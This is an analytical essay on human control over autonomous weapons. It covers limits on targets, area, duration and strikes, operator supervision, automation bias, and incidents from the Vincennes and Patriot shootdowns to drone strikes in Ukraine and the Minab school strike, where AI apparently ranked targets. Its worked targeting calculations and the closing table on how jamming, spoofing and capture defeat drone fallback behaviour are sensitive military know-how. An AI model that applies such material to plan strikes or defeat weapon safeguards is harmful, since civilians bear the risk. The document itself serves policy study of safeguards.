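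The mine treaties provide a precedent for the distinction, because most states have banned mines that a person sets off but not those meant for vehicles. The ICRC's reasoning about targets suggests why. A tank almost always remains a military object between the weapon's launch and impact, and it doesn't look much like anything civilians drive, whereas a man in a field may be a fighter, a farmer or a casualty, and may change from one to another while the weapon is in the air. Tank crews can also stop matching the target profile by climbing out and walking away. Civilians in ordinary cars, lorries and buses would keep their protection, because the restriction to objects that are military by nature excludes those vehicles.

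This answers the legal part of the objection well, though some risk remains because an armoured carrier may be full of wounded men or prisoners, and a crew may be trying to surrender without leaving the tank. It answers the part about dignity poorly. If every death requires a human decision about that life, as Asaro holds, then so do the deaths of a tank crew, and the prohibition should extend to any vehicle with people in it. The ICRC's line makes more sense as a judgment about where mistakes are most likely and a treaty is most achievable. A state that accepts it will still have to decide how much checking to require before an attack on a vehicle with people inside.

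## Limiting targets, area, duration and number of strikes

Under the ICRC's proposal, the same weapon can be acceptable on one mission and forbidden on another, depending largely on what the commander decides before launch. The commander can limit what the weapon attacks, where, for how long and how many times, and can try to keep civilians out of its way. These limits matter most for a weapon that will lose contact with its operator, because nobody can correct it later.

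Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, offer a useful way to sort such measures. Their report was a joint project of the ICRC and SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. They distinguish three kinds of control:

1. Controls on the weapon: its type of target and task, where and how long it operates, how large its effects are, and how to deactivate it.
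2. Controls on the environment: using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
3. Controls through supervision: letting the user watch the weapon and intervene.

Boulanin and colleagues want armies to combine all three. They argue that the law requires the user to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack, and to be able to limit those effects. Their scheme doesn't depend on any particular technology, so it should also fit weapons not yet built. But a commander still has to use both calculation and legal judgment to decide whether limits of ten square kilometres and one hour give reasonable certainty.

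Supervision needs a person, a link and enough time. Most of the other limits can be in place before the weapon leaves the ground.

### What the weapon may attack

A munition that homes in on radars might attack only one type of military radar, or anything that transmits on certain frequencies. A drone with image recognition typically has a list of object types and a minimum match score. The score is the software's estimate of how well the camera image fits a type. Stricter settings reduce mistakes but make the weapon miss more real targets, including any the enemy has covered with netting.

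Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration of software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. On screen, the software designated a military vehicle and gave an identification probability of 89%, and the drone then attacked automatically. One could expect about nine in ten such attacks to be correct only if testers had confirmed that objects scoring 89% are targets 89% of the time, and only in places like the one where they tested. The same score may go with many more mistakes in a town full of vans and tractors than on a test range, where nearly everything that looks like an armoured vehicle is one.

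A commander can also set almost no target profile and limit the attack by area alone. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, says Ukraine did this in a trial in 2024. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones went to the front line in a "Terminator Mode", without a video feed or any other link, to kill everything they found in a particular area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that ten drones were used. Such an attack is lawful only if the commander is right that the area contains only enemy fighters and that none of them is wounded or surrendering.

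### Where, how long and how often

An area limit reduces the number of things a weapon can misidentify as a target and lets the commander study the place beforehand. But the weapon has to track its position to stay inside the area. The enemy may jam satellite navigation, and a drone that instead compares the ground with stored pictures can lose track of its position over snow or ruins.

A time limit is harder to defeat because it needs only a clock. It also limits how far the weapon can travel. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and shuts down after six minutes can't get more than about ten kilometres from its launch point, even if its navigation fails. But a circle of that radius covers some 314 square kilometres, so the time limit is only a backup. The better reason to keep missions short is that the commander's information goes out of date. A photograph of an empty road is good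 evidence that the road will be empty for the next five minutes, but not for the next three hours.

A limit on the number of strikes contains the damage from unforeseen errors. Many small attack drones can strike only once because the strike destroys them, but ten launched together can make ten strikes. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole mission.

The US Department of Defense's directive requires some of these limits. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. The rule also covers semi-autonomous weapons.

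The rule sets no maximum, however. A commander who intends a munition to search a whole province for six hours complies as long as the munition stays in the province and stops on time. This is defensible, because no single figure would suit both the open sea and a city, and the rule still prohibits a weapon from drifting over its boundary or continuing to search after friendly troops have moved in. But it leaves the commander with the hard decision of how large an area is too large. And a weapon that is out of contact can't get further instructions, so it is only permitted to stop.

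### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A weapon searches 10 square kilometres for one enemy vehicle. There are 50 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, so it passes 500 of them, and it wrongly selects 1 in 1,000. The expected number of false selections is

500 × 0.001 = 0.5.

If the weapon finds the real target 90% of the time, it makes 0.9 correct selections per mission on average. Over many such missions, the share of selections that are correct is

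0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%.

A weapon that correctly identifies 99.9% of civilian vehicles still selects a civilian vehicle more than a third of the time, because civilian vehicles outnumber the target by 500 to one.

Now suppose the commander knows roughly where the target is and limits the search to 1 square kilometre around it. The weapon, running the same software, passes only 50 civilian vehicles, so the expected number of false selections falls to 0.05 and the share of correct selections rises to 0.9 / 0.95, or about 95%.

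This improvement depends on the commander having good intelligence about where the target is. If the commander picks the square kilometre at random from the original ten, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the target is inside. The weapon then makes 0.09 correct selections and 0.05 false ones per mission, so the share that are correct falls back to 64%. The smaller area still puts fewer civilians at risk on each mission, but each strike is no more likely to be correct.

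The commander's estimate of traffic can also be wrong. For example, fighting may start nearby after launch, and people may flee through the area in their cars.

| Civilian vehicles per square km | Correct selections, searching 10 square km | Correct selections, searching 1 square km |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (as planned) | 64% | 95% |
| 100 | 47% | 90% |
| 200 | 31% | 82% |

With four times the expected traffic, more than two-thirds of the selections in the large area are wrong. Underestimating traffic causes far fewer wrong selections in the small area, so a small area also offers some protection against the commander's own mistakes. A longer mission has a similar effect to heavier traffic. If 250 new civilian vehicles enter the large area every hour, a two-hour search exposes about 1,000 vehicles to the weapon instead of 500, and the share of correct selections drops to 47%.

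Limiting the target profile or the number of strikes also helps. A stricter profile might cut false selections to 1 in 10,000 while lowering the chance of finding the target to 70%. At the planned level of traffic, 93% of selections in the large area would then be correct. The commander could instead keep the original profile and allow only one strike. If the weapon meets vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it selects, it hits the target on about 71% of missions, hits a civilian vehicle on 23%, and attacks nothing on 6%. This more than halves the expected number of civilian vehicles hit per mission, from 0.5 to 0.23, but the enemy vehicle escapes more often.

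Real errors would be less evenly spread. Software that mistakes one model of delivery van for a military truck will probably mistake most vans of that model, and an average error rate from a test without those vans would not predict how the software performs around them. The enemy may also add decoys.

A commander who has made this calculation can at least compare the results with it. Over ten missions without a cap on strikes, the weapon should make about 14 selections. If it makes 30, either traffic has risen or the target profile matches something it shouldn't. But the commander can only check this if someone receives the count. If the weapon destroys itself without reporting back, the only evidence is wreckage and witness accounts.

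### Keeping civilians out

Controls on the environment reduce the number of civilians present where a weapon searches, rather than limiting the search itself. At sea or in the air, an armed force can announce a closed zone and check it by radar. On land, it can fence off a site, close roads or warn people to leave.

In the example, an evacuation that removed 90% of the civilian vehicles from the full 10 square kilometres would raise the share of correct selections to 95%. That is as good as shrinking the area to a tenth, and the commander doesn't need to know where the target is. But people's movements are far harder to control reliably than a software setting. Some residents stay because they are ill or never hear the warning, and they keep their legal protection, so the commander can't treat everyone who remains as an enemy. Others come back to feed animals or look for relatives. If most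 evacuees return an hour later, the gain disappears while the weapon is still searching. Somebody therefore has to watch the area for as long as the weapon is active and be able to end the mission if civilians appear.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone, a small aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Most of the coverage relies on Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

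Drone experts and Ukrainian officers told Kramer that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where it was supposed to choose the exact point to hit by itself, most likely propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

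There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. Investigators examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city and found cameras and small commercial Nvidia computers, but no antennas. The drone flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air defence officials said none of them emitted radio signals.

That doesn't show that the drone chose its own target. A drone that flies to programmed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, and it could use a camera and a computer just to find its way. The important evidence was on the computer, which was unencrypted. Ukrainian officials say they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and code showing which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. Outsiders know about this code only from those officials and the experts who worked with them. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the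 wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the article. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that those computers were its product.

Ukrainian officials have an interest in publicising Russian misconduct, but their account of how the drone was meant to work is probably right, because it is detailed and Ukraine had already found similar wreckage before July 6. Any claim about what the drone had selected when it crashed, if anything, is a guess. The three victims died because the drone flew into a building, and nobody has shown that its software had misidentified them as a target.

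The case suggests that limits set before launch are not enough to protect civilians. By the investigators' account, the mission was tightly limited: the operators had chosen one small place, and the software was restricted to a narrow class of targets. But the place was a petrol station in a city where, local air defence officials say, Russia has been aiming its experimental drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. Limits hold a weapon to its commander's intentions, so they don't protect civilians when the commander intends to hit a petrol station. They also tend to specify only where a weapon may select targets, but a drone can crash and explode anywhere along its route, so a careful commander would also have to consider the people under the flight path.

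Kramer also reports that some experts hold the opposite view, that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons because a weapon that can check its target before striking is safer than an unguided shell. This argument has some merit, since a shell fired at a truck's last known position can't detect that a bus has taken its place. But better target recognition would not have saved the people in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone's navigation failed.

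### How the strike became a "first"

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Her claim is limited to civilian deaths, Russian drones and documented cases.

The Insider kept close to this wording, but other outlets did not. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described the deaths as the first of any kind that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), from a Canadian peace campaigner's newsletter, suggested that no weapon in the war had previously been shown to pick a target entirely by itself, a claim not limited to deaths or to Russian weapons. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia*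 (2026) went furthest, attributing to the Times the claim that no AI-operated equipment had killed anyone before.

OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, more cautiously calls the strike "one of the first confirmed cases". But it wrongly states that the drone independently selected and struck the petrol station. People chose the station, and the drone hit a wall.

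If Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 trial is true, it contradicts the broadest claims of a "first". New Scientist published the account in June 2026, two months before Kramer's article, and also called it a first, as the title of the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records. That claim relies on a drone maker's word about a trial of its own product. The drones sent back no video, so any knowledge of who died must have come from another source. Bondar's claim holds whether or not the account is true, because the drones in the trial were Ukrainian and the reported dead were soldiers. Under the ICRC's definition, which includes mines, autonomous weapons have been killing people for generations.

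### The Swedish test

In September 2026, several outlets reported a January test on a snow-covered range in Sweden of ALMA, a small BAE Systems drone running Scaleout's software. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission and pressed the button to start it. They kept a pilot on standby and a link open throughout, but the pilot never took over.

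*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map that a human had drawn, which presumably marked the area where it could attack. If so, the test used all three controls that Boulanin and colleagues describe: a limit on the weapon, a test range to keep civilians away and a pilot who could intervene.

By contrast, *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) presents the company's drones as needing no human input or outside communications. The two accounts are compatible, because the software ran on the drone itself and may well be able to work without a link, although the link stayed open in this test. The test is good evidence that a small drone can find, rank and attack a target using its onboard computer, but not of what it would do after hours out of contact. One correct choice on a test range also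 can't show whether the software would wrongly select one civilian vehicle in 1,000 or one in ten. The public account of the strike has little official support. According to InternetUA, the BAE Systems Bofors press release about the three-day event didn't mention it.

Ranking targets makes limits harder to set because some object always ranks first. If the armoured vehicle had driven away, the next object, perhaps a tractor, would have moved to the top, and the drone might have attacked it unless the software also required a minimum value. The commander of such a weapon needs to know what it will do when the area contains no proper target.

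An army can also search a large area with drones without letting them strike automatically. *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, from Norway's defence research establishment (FFI), describes how soldiers might send a new drone swarm to find every enemy target in a large area. The operator would then decide what to do about each one. The swarm could make as many false selections as the weapon in the example, but a false selection would kill someone only if the operator accepted it.

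## Giving the operator time and information to intervene

An operator who must approve each target before a strike protects civilians only by rejecting the wrong ones. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Accidents in 1988 and 2003 had already given them good reason to think so.

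### When supervision is real

Supervision is real when the operator understands the system, sees the relevant information, has time to decide and can refuse without penalty. Each condition is necessary. For example, even an expert with complete information cannot intervene effectively with only half a second to act.

To understand a system, an operator mostly needs to know what it gets wrong. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to a general's remarks reported by Air Force Times. An operator who relied only on that confidence figure would have approved mostly errors.

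The operator also needs evidence that is independent of the software's conclusion. If the screen shows only a red symbol marked "missile", the operator can only agree with it or guess. *Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) asks designers to give operators the underlying information in a form they can understand, and to have the machine give reasons for each target it proposes. It concedes that neural networks make both difficult. A second sensor is usually more useful than even a clear explanation, because software that has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier may still explain its choice fluently.

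Armies can easily overlook an operator's freedom to refuse a strike. If a commander counts targets struck per day, an operator who declines a doubtful target lowers the count, and nobody records the civilian bus that the operator spared. Commanders can change what they count, but they can't remove the danger of refusing in self-defence, where a crew that wrongly holds fire may be dead within a minute.

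An army can fix little of this after it buys the weapon, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which treats brittle and opaque software as a design problem that operators cannot repair. That is right about displays and reaction times, but commanders still control training, staffing and the treatment of people who refuse.

### Seven seconds for one missile

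Some invented numbers show how little time a defensive weapon may leave. A radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 metres a second, and the crew must stop it before it comes within 5 kilometres. The missile covers those 25 kilometres in 25 seconds. The radar and computer need 10 seconds to establish a track, and the interceptor needs 8 seconds to reach the missile. A person therefore has

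25 − 10 − 8 = 7 seconds

to notice the warning, read the display, decide and press a button. If two missiles arrive together, the person has 7 seconds for both. A missile flying faster than about 1,390 metres a second leaves no time at all, and neither does one that the radar first detects at 23 kilometres. Engineers can gain some time. A radar that sees 10 kilometres further raises the 7 seconds to 17.

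Seven seconds is too short for an operator to investigate a target. The operator can only act on something already known, such as that an airliner is due on the target's bearing. The crew therefore does most of the useful work earlier, when it checks what else is flying and decides whether to switch the weapon to automatic.

The weapon's default also matters if the operator freezes. A weapon that needs approval will hold its fire, and an incoming missile may hit the ship, while one that fires unless someone objects will fire, perhaps at an airliner.

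### Thirteen drones for one operator

Operators of slower weapons can run out of time too, because one person may have to watch many machines. Suppose twenty drones each send 6 requests an hour for permission to attack, and a proper check takes 45 seconds. The checks take

20 × 6 × 45 = 5,400 seconds

in every hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the work needs the full attention of 1.5 operators. Each drone takes up 270 seconds, and one operator can handle at most 3,600 / 270 = 13.3, or 13 drones.

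Even 13 is too many in practice, because the operator could keep up with 13 only if each request arrived just as the last one was finished. If requests come at random, some have to wait. The average wait is 45 × *b* / (2 × (1 − *b*)) seconds, where *b* is the share of the hour that the operator spends on checks.

| Drones | Share of operator's time | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
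| 5 | 38% | 14 seconds |
| 8 | 60% | 34 seconds |
| 10 | 75% | 68 seconds |
| 12 | 90% | 3 minutes 23 seconds |
| 13 | 98% | about 15 minutes |

Eight is a more realistic limit. A lorry doing 50 kilometres an hour travels about 470 metres in 34 seconds, which is tolerable if the drone keeps it in view. After 15 minutes, the scene described in the request may no longer exist. Drones that find the same column of vehicles will also send their requests at about the same time, which makes the waits longer.

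An operator who has to handle all twenty drones will probably spend only 30 seconds on each request, just enough to keep the queue from growing, and skip part of the check. Every request still gets an answer, so the only sign of trouble in the log is faster decisions.

Approval rates can't show whether operators are checking requests. A drone unit could test this by inserting requests that it knows to be wrong, with the weapons disabled, and counting the refusals. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way. Its scanners sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a harmless bag, and supervisors see whether the screener notices.

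### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry had found several contributing causes. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers a coded radio challenge, had failed. The classification criteria were also too broad. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than on the narrower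 set Iraq was likely to have.

FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was operating in "autonomous mode", which is misleading because the crew made the decision to fire. They had about a minute to decide. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so they had no proper link to headquarters or to a wider picture of the sky.

The crew followed their army training, which the Board found had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. A person was in the loop and had far more than 7 seconds, but had no independent evidence and was not used to questioning the system.

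On April 2 another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley attributes both incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures. In the second, the mode setting seems to have been decisive. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how units had begun keeping their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss, so that the system could not fire unless someone acted. When a false missile track appeared, the crew received an order to make the launchers ready. The computer was still set to fire automatically, so readying the launchers caused it to fire, which people had not expected.

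The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also gave a statistical explanation in its 2005 report on Patriot. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot batteries. The batteries therefore had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

Michael Vane, the general in charge of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the crews' performance. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* quotes his worry about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the army's later efforts on vigilance, wanted the army to reconsider which jobs it automated and to train crews for judgment as well as drill. A monitor who sees thousands of correct classifications has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong,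 and urging them to pay attention won't help for long. Ding (2024) makes a related point about accidents with military software, in which users made errors that the way developers built the systems had set them up to make.

A friendly-fire incident over Kuwait in 2026, which Kuwait and the United States acknowledged, may be a more recent case. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* describes a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot as the generally accepted cause, but anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. Until investigators determine the cause, the incident is poor evidence about automation.

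### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake. On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, they shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled route to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, had measured the airliner's altitude and course largely correctly.

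Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation compared the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending and accelerating towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might, but the recordings showed it climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. One operator had also reported a military code. Fogarty concluded that the military code probably came from another aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the shared civil and military airport that the airliner had just left. The operator had not moved the identification equipment's range setting to follow the airliner.

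Fogarty blamed stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data. The crew expected an attack, and once someone had called the aircraft an F-14 fighter, they interpreted later information to fit. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Commanders on the nearby frigate USS Sides were watching the same aircraft and judged it harmless. Fogarty also found that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone.

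The display was partly to blame. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Smaller readouts gave it as a number, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, the crew had to remember earlier readings and compare them during a gun battle. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended changing this. Aegis had also replaced the airliner's track number during the approach and reused the old one for another aircraft, which may have led someone to read out the wrong data.

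Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on Patrick Hew's article on the incident, which likens the captain to the man in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", who follows rules for handling Chinese characters without understanding any of them. A commander who receives labels and numbers can process them correctly and still not grasp that they describe an airliner. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want machines to present information "at the level of meaning". An upward arrow, for example, could have helped by showing that the airliner was climbing.

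The usual advice about how much to trust the machine seems too simple, because trusting it less would have helped the Patriot crew but hurt the Vincennes crew. A crew needs some way to tell which situation it is in, and neither crew had one. The Vincennes case also shows that a human decision is not a safeguard in itself, since people identified the target, chose to attack it and fired.

### Experiments on automation bias

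Psychologists have measured how often people follow a machine that is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer that flagged events. When the computer failed to flag an event, students with the computer responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, about 65% followed it, although the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

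In a follow-up study published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed the computer's wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events that it had failed to flag.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, which could be wrong, from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. If soldiers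 behave in the same way, a short introductory course could leave them worse at refusing an AI's wrong advice than no course at all.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of more than 500 people played drone operators. The researchers first showed them images of innocent victims so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, saw one again without its mark, and had to say which it was and whether to fire. A robot then gave an answer that was in fact random. When it disagreed with theirs, people changed their answer in about two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

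Bad advice from a machine can mislead even experts. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included judging its answers critically. Those who received sound advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

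None of these people was a trained weapons operator with a life at stake, so the percentages shouldn't be used directly in a risk assessment. Real operators know their equipment better, but they are also tired and frightened, and their machines are right often enough that operators learn to trust them. In Holbrook's experiments, people deferred to a machine even though it had given them no reason to trust it, so it seems doubtful that a careful warning to operators would be enough.

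### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead, including 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to coordinates people have given it, so the strike was not autonomous under any definition that governments use. The strike is relevant to supervision because the targeting staff used AI. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images and other intelligence, recommends targets, and incorporates Anthropic's language model, Claude. Air Force Times reported that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes,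 while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets.

The original error was human. The military's records still listed the school as part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base, which it had once been. A fence went up between 2013 and 2016, and satellite pictures later showed separate entrances and a painted sports field. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times.

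Accounts of AI's role in the strike changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed to outdated information, which gave reviewers little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. In September, people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had put the site on its list of recommended targets and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's report, notes that it did not describe the software as ordering or carrying out the attack. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also lists compressed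 timelines among the failures Bloomberg's sources described.

These accounts are compatible. People left a false record in the database, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and nobody caught it. It is unknown whether anyone would have caught it without Maven. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October 2026. Armies have also made this kind of mistake without AI, as when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of outdated maps and poor intelligence work.

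The best-supported criticism of the AI concerns speed. Air Force Times reported that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg's sources said that preparing target lists took minutes instead of hours. Many people shared the checking, and they may have prepared some targets long before. But specialists in civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, never assessed the site. An army that speeds up target suggestions while cutting the number of people who check them leaves less time for each check, as does a unit that gives twenty drones to one operator.

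US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI verification could work well if the software compares recent images with old ones and alerts a person when a playground appears, but it will confirm the earlier mistake if it relies on the same database.

### Schwarz's doubt about meaningful control

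The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks bad displays and hurried staff are only part of the problem. Her essay, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, appeared on an ICRC blog whose posts do not represent the organisation's views. She argues that technology shapes how its users think, so a weapon is not just a tool that people direct as they please. In her view, AI weapons leave less and less room for moral judgment.

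She gives three reasons. The first is that people tend to respond to computers with quick, automatic reasoning that ignores doubt and missing evidence. Training might correct this, but only if users can form an accurate idea of how the system fails, and AI makes that difficult. The second is that the machine can use only what someone has turned into data, and it identifies chairs and cats more reliably than friends and enemies. Users can't inspect its reasoning, so they can't easily challenge its results. The third is that armies want these weapons for their speed, but faster weapons leave less time to intervene.

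The argument from time is the strongest, since it amounts to the subtraction that left 7 seconds. But it applies only to fast weapons, not to a drone that circles for twenty minutes while someone studies its camera picture. The psychological argument is weaker than Schwarz needs it to be. Experiments show that people often defer to machines, but some participants kept to their own answers, and training reduced one kind of error. Soldiers without computers also fall back on automatic reasoning when they are frightened, so automatic reasoning alone can't be what separates an empty decision from a meaningful one.

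Schwarz's more modest conclusion is easier to accept. She allows that "meaningful human control" may be useful in law, but warns against assuming that someone who meets the legal test has made a moral decision. The officers who approved the Minab target may well have done what the procedure required of them.

### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini do not address Schwarz by name, but they offer a practical answer to doubts like hers. They accept that a single standard for every weapon will fail. A uniform demand for human approval would disable defences against rockets. The Dutch approach, which lets commanders exercise control at the planning stage, gives them too little over loitering munitions. They propose that the required control should depend on the weapon and its use, and they adapt a scale from Noel Sharkey:

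1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target, subject to human approval.
4. Software selects and attacks under human supervision.
5. Software selects and attacks with neither approval nor supervision.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. Level 3 would be enough for a target that planners had already chosen, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It would also be the minimum for South Korea's border robots. Level 4 would be acceptable for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets and shells. Weapons that loiter, swarm or learn would need control closer to levels 1 and 2. None of the proposed exceptions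 reaches level 5.

This scheme is valuable because it directs human attention to where it can help. Nobody has to approve the interception of each of thirty incoming rockets, but a person must make the choice when there is time and civilians are near. The scheme also gives negotiators something more definite to discuss than "meaningful human control".

But the levels are defined by who decides, so they are a poor guide to how well the decision is made. The Vincennes crew worked at level 1. The crew that shot down the Tornado worked roughly at level 3, and the people who chose the school in Minab as a target were at level 2 or 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognize that a nominal decision is not enough, and their proposed treaty would add duties on training and display design. Those duties matter at least as much as the levels, but other states would find it much harder to check compliance with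 them.

Their exception for defensive weapons also needs tightening. The Patriot crews and the captain of the Vincennes all believed they were defending themselves when they hit the wrong aircraft. Iron Dome is safer mainly because it targets rockets and shells, which carry no people. For a weapon that might mistake an airliner for an attacker, the rule should depend on what other air traffic is around. Supervision could be enough over a stretch of sea that the crew has confirmed is closed to other traffic. Beneath an air route, the crew should have to approve each shot and accept the risk of firing too late.

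## Building in stops, fallback behaviour and software limits

Even if an operator rejects a target in time, a jammer may block the command, or a broken part may keep the weapon from carrying it out. Engineers therefore also build in stops that don't need the operator: timers, metal blocks, software that overrides other software, and instructions for what the weapon should do when it receives no signal.

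### When the radio link fails

Designers decide in advance what a drone will do if it loses contact with its operator. It can return to its launch point, wait in the air for the link to come back, disarm itself, destroy itself, or continue its mission. A civilian drone should usually return, because its link normally fails by accident. In war, the enemy can break the link on purpose, and will do so whenever the drone's fallback behaviour would help them.

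Besides jamming a drone, the enemy can spoof or capture it. Spoofing means sending false signals, most often fake satellite navigation signals that give the drone a wrong position. Capture gives the enemy the drone's hardware and software, and perhaps its explosive.

| Fallback | Jamming | Spoofing | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Ends the mission cheaply | Can bring the drone to the wrong "home" | Unlikely unless spoofing brings the drone down |
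| Wait | Drains the battery, so the drone needs a further fallback | Can shift the waiting area over a town | Likely if the drone comes down intact |
| Disarm | Ends the mission cheaply | Has little further effect | Gives the enemy parts to reuse |
| Self-destroy | Lets the enemy choose roughly where the drone explodes | Can defeat a rule against exploding over houses | Leaves the least to find |
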